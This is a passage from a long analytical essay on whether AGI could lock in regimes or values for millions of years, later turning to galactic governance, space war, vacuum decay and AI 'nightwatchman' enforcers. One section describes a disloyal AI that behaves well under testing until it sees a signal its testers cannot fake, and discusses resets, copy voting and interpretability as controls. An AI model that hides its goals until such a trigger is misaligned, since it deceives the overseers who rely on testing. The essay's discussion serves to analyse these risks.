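The evidence for ageing is somewhat more convincing. Fragile states tend to collapse early, which would make the hazard rate appear to fall with age, so a rise is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Ciliberti's data fit a constant hazard well, but that does not rule out some ageing. He also estimated the average lifespan from the same data he used to test the fit, which makes a good fit more likely.

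For the very long run, the dispute hardly matters. If a state faces the same hazard rate h every year, its chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = e^(−ht),

so an even chance of lasting t years requires a hazard rate of about 0.69/t. An average life of 298 years implies a hazard of about 0.34 per cent a year. At that rate, a state has roughly three chances in a quadrillion of lasting 10,000 years.

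| Even chance of lasting | Hazard rate needed, per year | Compared with Ciliberti's empires |
|---|---|---|
| 207 years | 3.4 in 1,000 | The same |
| 10,000 years | 7 in 100,000 | About 50 times lower |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | About 5,000 times lower |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion | About 5 million times lower |
| 1 trillion years | 7 in 10 trillion | About 5 billion times lower |

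These figures describe regimes better than they describe values. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that the end of a state can mean anything from a general collapse to a coup that replaces one ruling family with another. Even Rome's change from republic to empire can count as the end of a state. Values often survive such events. Christians still read the Bible more than 1,500 years after the western Roman Empire fell, although they have changed their minds about much of what it requires.

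### Why totalitarian regimes ended

In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat after twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be brief, or whether these ended early through lucky accidents that future dictators could learn to avoid.

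Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. The founder may be willing to use unlimited terror, but he eventually dies, and his successors may not share his convictions. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader summarizes Caplan's view as being that the rulers after Stalin, ending with Mikhail Gorbachev, lost their nerve.

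Foreign rivals make the problem worse. *AGI and Lock-in* recounts Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut its future leaders off from such influences, but it would then risk falling dangerously far behind. North Korea has taken this risk. It has passed power from father to son twice, and it is much poorer than South Korea. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government, which would leave a regime without rivals.

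Solving succession might achieve less than he expects. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both views can be right, because that average includes many dictators whose rivals threw them out early, while Stalin and Mao died in office. But an immortal dictator would still have to prevent coups, defeat in war and changes in his own mind.

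### Preserving a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that AI could remove nearly all these causes of change. An institution would need to preserve its goals, find agents to carry them out faithfully, and prevent anything from disrupting it. The essay assumes that AGI exists and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and arm it. It claims that lock-in would then be feasible, not that anyone is likely to attempt it. An argument that lock-in is unlikely could therefore be correct without refuting the essay's main claim.

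Written laws preserve words better than intentions. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about gene editing, because they recorded too little of what they believed. The essay suggests storing a mind instead, such as a copy of a human brain running on a computer, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle what the American constitution means.

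A digital mind is a long string of numbers, which computers can copy exactly. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies in different places and replaces any failed ones once a year. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing between repairs, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

Even over a trillion years, the total risk would be only about one in 100 million.

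Errors that nobody notices are harder to deal with, because a corrupted copy may still appear to work. The simplest remedy is to compare the copies and trust the majority. With eleven copies and the same 1 per cent risk, the majority would be wrong in about four years out of every ten billion, even if all the faulty copies agreed. Engineers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each stage on several machines and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation with w steps, the total work then grows roughly as w log w, which is practical even for enormous calculations.

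These results assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose one software flaw had a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every copy at once. That risk would be 100 trillion times greater than the one in the first example, and the mind would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a million years. More copies with the same flaw would not help. The institution could use different kinds of hardware and software, run by different operators, but each new operator would be another group that could tamper with the copies. Still, preserving information is the best-supported part of the argument, because engineers already do it on a smaller scale.

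### Loyal machines

A stored goal has no effect unless someone acts on it. AI systems could replace the officials and soldiers that past rulers needed for this if designers solved alignment, the problem of reliably giving an AI the goals they intend.

Nobody has solved AI alignment, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a lasting institution needs to solve only an easier version of it. Roughly human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. The AI's goals could also differ slightly from the founders' goals, since one small error at the start might do less damage than passing values imperfectly through thousands of human generations. The institution could also use slow, expensive safety methods, because it could forbid everyone else to use faster and riskier systems.

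Only an institution that is already dominant would have the last of these advantages. Before becoming dominant, it would have to compete with rivals who might skip the precautions, so it might come to power using AI systems it did not fully understand.

If alignment turned out to be impossible, the essay's claim that people could make a wide range of chosen goals last would fail. According to the essay, misaligned AI systems would then probably rule the world, so history would still not continue as before. The essay leaves open whether their rule would be stable. If alignment is merely difficult, the claim still stands, but people are less likely to solve the problem in time.

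### When machines change their minds

A well-aligned AI might not stay aligned. Value drift is gradual, unintended change in the goals of a person, an institution or an AI system. Error correction cannot prevent it, because a computer can work perfectly while the mind running on it learns something that changes its goals.

How serious this is depends on how an AI stores its goals. If they sit in a separate part of the system that learning never alters, the institution only has to protect that part. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and a new experience can change them. If an AI's goals are like this, the institution will need other safeguards.

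One option is to reset AI systems often. An AI that answers routine questions could return to its original state every day. An AI engineer that spends years designing a reactor could not, because it would forget its work. Instead, the institution could have a less experienced copy check each design for dangers before approving it. For difficult or important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order and let them discuss the answer.

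A majority vote among many copies removes random drift, but not a tendency that most of them share. Suppose 101 copies judge a case independently, and some new information gives each a 40 per cent chance of abandoning the original values. The majority will abandon those values only about 2 per cent of the time. If each copy's chance is 60 per cent, the majority will abandon them about 98 per cent of the time.

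To catch a shared tendency, the institution could give an accurate summary of the decision to copies that had not seen the new information. If those copies were confident that the decision broke a rule they never wanted broken, the institution could treat it as drift, then train simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from everyone else. A very fearful institution could ban philosophy altogether, or stop technological progress to avoid ever facing a new kind of decision.

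Testing might miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of a number too large for them to factor. Closer supervision whenever such a signal appeared would help, as would tools for reading an AI's intentions from its internal workings. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but acknowledges that it cannot identify and rule out every possible source.

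That admission matters most for a regime that wanted to keep learning for a million years, because it would have to trust safeguards that nobody has tested for even a century. A regime content to stagnate would give its machines much less to learn, so drift does not rule out stability for every regime. Stagnation would still limit its lifespan, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in one or two billion years, and a regime that had stopped inventing too early could not leave.

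Some of these methods would be appalling if used on humans. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that AI systems may also deserve moral consideration, in which case repeatedly resetting and testing them could be a moral catastrophe. This might deter a decent government, but an unscrupulous one could still do it.

Reflection could also lead institutions to the same values, largely regardless of where they started, if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover. The essay concedes that its claim about stabilising many different values would then be false for institutions that kept thinking about philosophy. Those institutions might still become perfectly stable once they agreed. Institutions that refused to think further could preserve their original values, so convergence makes the future depend less on its founders only if most institutions are open-minded.

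### Disasters, rebels and rivals

*AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural disasters is about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. That risk alone would be slightly too high for a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years. But the estimate is for human civilisation, and machines would be harder to destroy. The main global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is that dust blocks the sunlight that plants need. Machines with nuclear power or several years of stored energy could wait for the dust to clear, and biological diseases would not affect them. A regime run by machines might therefore outlive the people it ruled.

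Rebels would be weak if the regime did not need their labour and had far more loyal AI systems than there were people. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme case of one AI constantly watching each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's annual output. The essay reports that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would fall to about $3 trillion after thirty years, or 3 per cent of the world's output in 2022.

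A regime might need much less surveillance than that. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it, and from leaving to settle parts of space beyond its reach. It might also have to suppress any ideas that could corrupt its AI systems. Otherwise its subjects could say what they liked, and even vote to change many laws, without endangering it. The essay's main uncertainty here is cybersecurity. If a regime used similar software everywhere, a single attack could compromise all of its systems.

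Two regimes might also protect each other. MacAskill suggests that countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, if each side could inspect the other's systems well enough to detect cheating. The treaty might then outlast the governments that signed it.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues with especially high confidence that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if society stagnated completely. Leaving aliens aside, the essay rates it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and says the arguments support a probability of at least 20 per cent. Alien civilisations are the one rival that a dominant institution could not keep weak, but the essay cites a model in which humanity probably won't see one for billions of years.

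### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

Values could also last because the people who hold them survive. MacAskill argues that new technology might end ageing, or let rulers continue as digital minds. A ruler who expected to live for a million years would have a selfish reason to make the regime last that long, even without an ideology to defend. Such a ruler might also solve the problem of disloyal officials by filling the government with copies of himself, as Stalin does in MacAskill's example.

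That example has a weakness. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that copies of the same person could come into conflict, because human goals are partly selfish and each copy would pursue its own happiness. In a government made up entirely of Stalins, many would want to be in charge. Immortality also wouldn't necessarily preserve a person's values, which might change much more over five thousand years than over fifty.

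Rulers might prevent this by altering themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could ever change his mind. Ordinary people might come under social pressure to make similar changes, such as becoming incapable of sympathising with a political view their community hates. Some changes would leave people with little reason to reverse them, for example if they chose to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire.

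Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. MacAskill expects most new minds after AGI to be artificial, with preferences that their makers choose, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who were designed to support him sincerely and never rebel.

This could also happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones take up better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, a free society could end it by giving every child its parents' moral views. Each family's choice might seem harmless, but together these choices would leave the society without the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

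None of these methods avoids the problem of drift. Designers would need to understand minds well enough to predict how they would behave after centuries of experience, and to keep some of their values constant without making them too rigid to function. But a regime that combined the methods could survive the failure of any one of them. If some designed citizens changed their minds, loyal AI police might still stop a revolution.

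### Getting safer faster than time passes

A regime would not need all this technology at the start if it could reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", where it uses each period in power to secure a longer one. How long it survives depends on how fast its risk of failure falls.

With a constant 10 per cent risk in each period, the regime is certain to fall eventually. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the regime's chance of lasting for ever is

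0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

If a regime's risk of collapse in each period shrinks fast enough, all the later risks add up to less than those in the first few periods, and the regime could last forever. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risk started at 10 per cent and dropped to a half, then a third, then a quarter of that level and so on, the regime would last far longer than under a constant risk but would still be certain to collapse eventually.

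| Periods survived | Constant 10% risk | Risk of 10% divided by the period's number | Risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 81% |

Lasting for ever is much harder than lasting a million years. If the periods double from ten years, as in MacAskill's example, 17 of them add up to about 1.3 million years. Even with a 10 per cent risk of ending in each period, the regime would have a 17 per cent chance of lasting that long, mainly because the doubling spreads the same risk over more and more years.

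No ruler can count on the risk continuing to fall like this. A regime can learn from failed coups and software faults, but not from an attack that destroys it. Some dangers may also have a minimum level that no precaution can reduce. A constant risk of one in a million per year would leave a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years and practically no chance of surviving a billion.

Rulers might begin this process simply to protect themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that wars and shifts of power might speed up because AI could think much faster than people. If political history ran a thousand times faster, an empire's average lifespan would shrink from three centuries to less than four months. A government that wanted only to last for its members' natural lifetimes would then have to become far more stable than any past state. Once it had done so, it might need little extra effort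 to become more stable still.

### Competition and thin evidence

Many causes of change are easier to remove than competition. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* lists several that technology could reduce, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to see what is going on. He adds that elected governments now seek change because they want to improve people's lives, and might lose interest once there was little left to improve. But a government with complete control over its own society could still face attack from another.

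Robin Hanson made this criticism on his blog, Overcoming Bias. On Karnofsky's account, Hanson expects competition to fill the world with beings who work nearly all the time, because the population will grow until they have to do so to survive. A regime that gave its citizens long holidays might preserve its values and still lose its territory to harder-working neighbours.

*AGI and Lock-in* offers a partial answer. People with different values are often good at different things, but a well-aligned AI might design weapons equally well whatever its owner's ultimate goal. Values would then have less effect on who won, though they would still affect how much each regime invested. If two regimes started out equal, and one grew by 3 per cent a year while the other spent more on its citizens and grew by 2 per cent, the first would be about 130 times larger after 500 years. Faster growth would stop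 being an advantage once there were no new resources to use, but by then it could have decided who owned them.

A regime could not remain stable indefinitely if its rivals could always conquer it. This objection does not refute the case in *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes an institution that already dominates everyone else. Karnofsky thinks rivalry could also end if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easier to defend than to attack. Competition therefore makes lock-in less likely but does not rule it out.

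Hanson's future would also be fairly predictable, though nobody would have chosen it. Karnofsky distinguishes it from a future in which governments lock in whatever they like and from one that stays free and unpredictable. He argues that if this century determines which of the three comes about, this century will matter enormously even if no government ever achieves lock-in.

Karnofsky acknowledges that he has little evidence. He calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which fills many of the gaps but is still an argument about machines and institutions that do not exist. With so little evidence, it remains uncertain whether permanent regimes are possible.

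Direct evidence that a regime could last for millions of years would be almost impossible to collect. To be 95 per cent confident that a type of regime had a constant hazard rate below seven in ten million per year, an observer would need to watch a thousand independent examples for more than 4,000 years without a single failure. Anyone who set up such a regime would have to rely on theory, simulations and tests of its parts, and the people living under it would be part of its first full trial.

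## Could anyone govern a civilisation spread across the stars?

A regime that lasted for millions of years would have time to settle much of the galaxy, but distance might then weaken its control more than age did, because no message can travel faster than light. A government on Earth could receive a reply from an official on the Moon with a delay of less than three seconds, but a reply from the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than eight years.

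### Ruling by letter

| From Earth to | One-way message | Question and answer | Force arrives after an offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 7 months to nearly 3 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 13 years |
| Far side of the Milky Way | up to 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 300,000 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 7.5 million years |

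The last column assumes that news of the offence travels at light speed and that the government then sends ships at half that speed, or today's rockets to Mars.

Earth could govern Mars, but would find it hard to command directly. A base there cannot wait for instructions during an emergency, as *From Territorial Scale to Distributed Agency* points out, so people or machines there must have the authority to act. Courts could still work by correspondence, and police could eventually arrive. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* expects practical power to pass to whoever runs the relays, docking queues and insurance. Those operators might then impose an embargo by letting a habitat's access keys expire, without needing patrol ships.

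These methods would start to fail at the nearest star. A defendant there who appealed to a court on Earth would wait most of a decade for the ruling, and a self-sufficient colony could ignore it. Punishment would lose its meaning across the galaxy, because a fleet sent to the far side of the Milky Way would arrive about 300,000 years after the crime, roughly as long as our species has existed.

European empires governed territories that took months to reach by ship. Kevin Kohler, cited in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), puts the historical limit on this delay at about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. *Planetary Unity and Galactic Empires* gives a similar figure of 110 days, which is 7 per cent of the time light takes to reach the nearest star.

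Both figures are probably too low. Spain held the Philippines for more than three centuries, although a governor in Manila could wait two years for a reply to a letter. Letters usually crossed the Pacific to Mexico and then the Atlantic. The crown coped by giving up close control. Colonial officials could set aside an unsuitable order with the formula "I obey but do not comply" and ask the king to reconsider. When an official's term ended, a judge heard complaints against him and could fine him.

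That system relied on officials who wanted to go home with their money and reputation, and on colonies that needed Spanish trade. Settlers at another star might need nothing from Earth and never plan to return. If very long-lived rulers were digital minds, they could make the delay feel shorter by slowing down their thinking. At a thousandth of normal speed, eight and a half years would seem like three days. But any colony that refused to slow down could plan and build a thousand times faster than its rulers.

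A government could also station its forces in advance. *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial civilisations, suggests that a galactic government might place outposts and supply depots near populated systems and send warships from them by remote control. An order to launch the warships would still take years to arrive, so a faster response would require outposts that could act without one.

### Why defenders might win

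A central government would matter less if settlements could not conquer one another. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that war between galaxies would be defence dominant, meaning that holding territory would take far fewer resources than conquering it. He imagines a civilisation in Andromeda attacking one in the Milky Way, when each controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent.

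Wiblin's *War in space* assesses how attacks with lasers, fast projectiles or invasion ships would fare. Dyson swarms across a galaxy might fire their lasers together and deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single spot, enough to blow the Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second. The beam would arrive without warning. But gunners 2.5 million light years away would see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take just as long to arrive. A habitat that kept changing course at 10 kilometres a second could by then be anywhere within about 170 light years of where they saw it, but planets and stars could not dodge.

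A projectile can steer as it approaches, but it travels more slowly than light. One that left Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders would only need to deflect it. If their lasers pushed it sideways by one metre per second a year before impact, it would miss by more than 30,000 kilometres unless it could steer back.

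Invasion ships have the worst prospects because they must stop. They need to carry fuel for braking, and their exhaust would point straight at the defenders, probably for thousands of years. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints this part of the essay, including Millidge's point that magnetic sails would also give the fleet away, because they brake by dragging on the thin gas between the stars, which produces heat.

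The defenders still have to prepare. Wiblin describes them taking stars apart for fuel, scattering their people among billions of moving habitats and hunting down any self-replicating probes that get through. Millidge allows that an attacker might fight out of hatred even if it lost more than it gained, or crush a young civilisation before it had spread out. He also assumes that nobody finds a way around the known limits of physics.

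The argument is weaker between neighbouring stars. A projectile launched from the nearest star at 90 per cent of light speed would give less than six months' warning, and at 99 per cent about two weeks. The habitat that could hide anywhere within 170 light years could here hide only within about 18 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A Dyson swarm could not hide at all, and Lacki's work on collisions suggests that a few well-aimed hits might start a cascade that ground it to dust.

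*Colder War* argues that war in space would favour the attacker. It compares such a war to nuclear war, where the only defence against a bomb is to dig, and says that deterrence would fail and pre-emptive strikes would become likely. The cases for attacker and defender could both hold, because destroying a neighbour is easier than conquering it. War might never gain anyone territory, but a frightened or vengeful ruler could still kill billions of people.

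If defence does dominate, a small democracy could survive next to a much larger dictatorship, but the dictatorship would be equally safe from the democracy. A ruler might create vast numbers of digital minds and torment them, and Forethought warns that the resulting suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Outsiders might be unable to stop it. They might not even find out, because a computer running minds in agony would probably look much like one running happy minds from a distance.

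Wiblin suggests a civilisation that objects to its neighbour's conduct could bargain instead of fighting. That might work for many disputes, but a ruler who learned that others would make concessions to prevent cruelty would have a reason to threaten more of it.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Defence dominance also makes it more valuable to arrive first. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what might happen if empty stars belonged to whoever reached them first and nobody enforced any other rule. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up resources for a while and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. If R is the amount they have to spend on seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number they must launch for one to survive the journey, then at the frontier each colony founds on average

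G = R / (C × A)

new ones. Suppose G is greater than 1. Some colonists could then launch earlier, or send their seeds faster, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and claim the empty stars, and their descendants would become the new frontier. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1, because colonists who hurried any more would die out. Each colony on the leading edge then spends all it can on seeds, of which on average only one survives to found another colony.

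This outcome could occur even if nobody wanted it. Colonists might begin with many different values, but those who stopped to build universities would fall behind. Hanson expects even the few who remained behind the frontier to be in a hurry to leave, so large regions would contain vast unused resources and hardly any people.

A race to settle other galaxies could waste a lot of energy on small gains in speed. Getting a probe to 99.99 per cent of light speed takes more than eleven times as much energy as getting it to 99 per cent. On a journey of a million light years, the faster probe would arrive about 10,000 years sooner, cutting the travel time by 1 per cent. A settler with no rivals would have little reason to use the extra energy, but in a race those 10,000 years could decide who owned a galaxy.

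It is less clear how much would be lost. Even Armstrong and Sandberg's most energy-intensive plan for reaching every galaxy in range would use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's lifetime output. If reaching top speed takes no more energy than that, colonists could race first and live well afterwards. Selection would also have little time to act, because that plan needs only two or three generations of probes, whereas Hanson assumes a long series of hops. Forethought is unsure how much of a star's energy anyone could quickly turn into extra speed.

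An enforceable agreement could prevent the race, though its members would also have to settle how to divide the stars. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### One reckless system among millions

People often defend space settlement as insurance, since an asteroid that destroyed the Earth would spare a colony elsewhere. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, accepts this for disasters that stay in one place, but argues that settlement increases the danger from disasters that can start in one star system and spread to all the others. His examples include self-replicating machines built to kill, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

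Vacuum decay would cause the most complete destruction. Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill all space, but ours may only be a false vacuum, with a still lower state, the true vacuum, beyond an energy barrier. Binder (2026), in *Destroying the universe*, compares the decay to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. When someone opens the bottle, the gas would be more stable outside the liquid, but only bubbles above a critical size grow, and smaller ones collapse. A large enough bubble of true vacuum would likewise grow and destroy everything it reached. It would expand at nearly the speed of light, so nobody could outrun it or get more than a moment's warning.

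The idea that some such disaster is possible has become known as the "vulnerable universe" hypothesis, after the argument in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that some technologies would devastate almost any civilisation without strong controls. Suppose there are N independent star systems, and each has a chance p per year of setting off such a disaster. The chance that at least one has done so after t years is

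1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pNt).

If a million systems each carry a one-in-a-billion risk per year, the combined risk is one in a thousand per year, and the odds become even within about 700 years.

| Independent systems | Time until even odds, at one in a billion per system per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 690 million years |
| 1,000 | 690,000 years |
| 1 million | 690 years |
| 1 billion | 8 months |
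| 100 billion | 2.5 days |

These are times until a disaster starts. The disaster could still take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, but by then many other systems would probably have started their own.

This calculation fails if physics forbids such disasters. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about this and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 46 per cent chance that our vacuum is a false one. If it is, they gave an average chance of 19 per cent that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay, but eleven of the 20 said zero and five said 90 per cent or more. Some of the sceptics argued that any experiment a civilisation could attempt had already occurred naturally in the hot early universe. Those at the other extreme thought that sufficiently advanced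 technology could do anything the laws of physics allow.

Binder puts the overall chance that a civilisation could deliberately trigger decay at about 25 per cent. He estimates that one route would take less than a kilojoule, roughly the energy needed to lift a heavy adult by a metre. But that energy would have to form an extremely precise pattern of Higgs particles in a tiny region, and ordinary collisions produce debris instead. Even a galaxy-sized civilisation would find this very hard, so a one-in-a-billion chance per ordinary star system may be much too high. Still, a 25 per cent chance that the universe has such a weakness is too large to ignore.

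The risks might also not be independent. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that every system is perfectly safe, perhaps because they all run the same reliable AI, and a 10 per cent chance that every system has a yearly risk of one in 100 million. The average yearly risk per system is still one in a billion, but the chance of disaster can never exceed 10 per cent. Stone regards such similarity as one of the best reasons for hope, because if careful thinkers everywhere come to agree about what matters, few will want to destroy the universe. He says his confidence that these dangers are real ranges from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the day.

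Distance offers some protection, but only slowly. Probes flying in opposite directions at nearly light speed can still signal each other, as one reader of Stone's post pointed out after another suggested they would soon be out of reach. Speeds near that of light do not simply add up, so if each probe leaves home at 70 per cent of light speed, their speed relative to each other is 94 per cent. Cosmic expansion would take billions of years to isolate distant regions. In Binder's model, settlers at the frontier can stay ahead of a disaster that begins behind them if they spread at the speed of light. If they spread more slowly, and disasters are common enough and start early enough, almost nobody survives.

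### A nightwatchman on every probe

If nobody can punish an offence in time, someone has to prevent it on the spot. Forethought proposes putting a superintelligent AI enforcer, called a nightwatchman, on every interstellar probe. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. The idea also appears in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

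First, people would write a short universal code that forbids seizing other people's property, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. They might delay all launches until they had thought it through and knew most of what technology could do. Every probe would then carry a nightwatchman, which would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony around it. It would watch large industrial projects and the building of new superintelligences, and stop anything the code prohibited. It would also hold back any probe that lacked its own nightwatchman or broke rules against racing, so the system would spread as fast as settlement did.

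Everything else would be up to the inhabitants. The nightwatchman might also enforce contracts between distant systems if both sides asked it to, and perhaps collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone. Legitimate authorities could send it updates, such as a new prohibition that people had voted for or a warning about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe.

This would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but without a capital or a ruler. It would handle delay better than a fleet could, because the orders and the force to carry them out would arrive together. Updating the code would still be slow. A vote started at one edge of the galaxy could take 200,000 years, because the question would have to reach the far side and the answers would have to come back. In the meantime, nightwatchmen in different places would enforce different versions of the code.

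Forethought raises several objections to its own proposal. The code would be a form of lock-in, and could stop moral and social progress if it were too broad or too hard to change. If it were too narrow or too easy to change, rogues would find ways around it. The nightwatchmen would need to be almost perfectly reliable. To keep the total risk from a million systems below 1 per cent over a billion years, each would need a yearly chance of failure of at most about one in 10¹⁷. Backup copies could guard against random breakdowns, but a bug that every nightwatchman shared could ruin every settled world at once.

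Using many different designs would reduce that danger but create another. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every system has a flawed nightwatchman. With fifty, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one design is flawed, though the flaw would probably affect only about a fiftieth of the systems. Fifty designs are therefore safer if the main danger is a nightwatchman enslaving the people it guards, but one design is safer if a single lapse could destroy the universe.

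Surveillance is the drawback that ordinary people would feel most. A nightwatchman might have to inspect every large industrial site in its star system and audit how people used their computers. Forethought hopes that it could ignore nearly everything it saw. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once all reachable stars were settled and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. The separation would keep a later disaster in one region from reaching the others, but switching off the nightwatchmen would leave victims of cruelty without protection.

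The proposal depends on people being able to prove that a nightwatchman would enforce the narrow code and nothing else. Its proponents say they would probably oppose it without such strong guarantees. Nobody can give these guarantees for today's AI systems, so by the proposal's own standard nobody should build a nightwatchman yet.

A reader who replied to *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people first expand their resources tenfold within the solar system, see what goes wrong, and repeat this several times before anyone leaves. Going from today's power use per person to an equal share of the Sun's output would take about thirteen such steps. Expanding in stages would reveal many failures while help was only hours away, but not those that appear only when help takes years to arrive.

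### The case for staying at home

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney doubts that better planning would make expansion safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that enthusiasts overlook what space technology has already done. Rockets that carry satellites grew out of the same work as missiles that can deliver a nuclear warhead to another continent in half an hour. A civilisation able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Whoever controlled the space around the planet might be able to dominate everyone on it.

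Deudney expects colonies to make matters worse. Like Cockell, he thinks life in sealed habitats would favour despotism. Waller, in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*, expects the founders of colonies to include private backers as well as states, so a despot there might be a company. As settlements grew independent, their people would come to differ from people on Earth, first in culture and perhaps later in biology, and rivalry could lead to wars far more destructive than any on one planet. Deudney wants people to hold back from colonising space and to use it to protect the Earth, for example by monitoring the climate and verifying arms control. As one reader recalls in the discussion of Stone's post, Deudney regards a self-sustaining colony on Mars as the point of no return.

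Émile Torres, a philosopher influenced by Deudney, extends the argument to the stars. In Nautilus, Torres uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely, because different branches of humanity would have little reason to trust one another and no common government to keep the peace.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects this in his reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He agrees that planners should take the danger of vast suffering seriously, but calls the picture of a war of all against all "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He worries more that people will believe it and so delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. He is right that humanity can't stay on Earth forever, because the Sun is brightening.

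The fear of war is most convincing inside the solar system, where messages and weapons travel quickly enough for one side to win and most people would still live on planets that cannot move. Millidge's earlier *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017) calls planets a "deathtrap" for this reason, and says that expanding into space is practically the worst thing an Earth nation could do for its own security. This is consistent with his later view that defenders have the advantage, which applies to civilisations that have already spread out. The most dangerous period could therefore be early on, when there are enough colonies to fight over but too few to survive a war.

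Ćirković's worry about delay is weaker if the delay is temporary, because on Ord's figures a few centuries of restraint would lose almost nothing. Making everyone wait would be much harder, because Deudney's restraint and Forethought's nightwatchmen both require an authority in the solar system that can stop every unauthorised launch. A single group with a working swarm and a few grams of replicator could defeat either plan.

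## Who would own the stars, and could the first division be undone?

A group that launched probes without permission might soon occupy thousands of star systems, but under present law it would not own any of them. Lawyers disagree about how that law applies to mining asteroids, and it barely addresses sharing sunlight or settling other stars.

### The law in 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds more than 110 countries, including all the major space powers, calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". It forbids "national appropriation" of outer space and everything in it by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do there, so most lawyers conclude that no government can give a company title to an asteroid. The treaty leaves open whether a company owns the ore it digs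 up.

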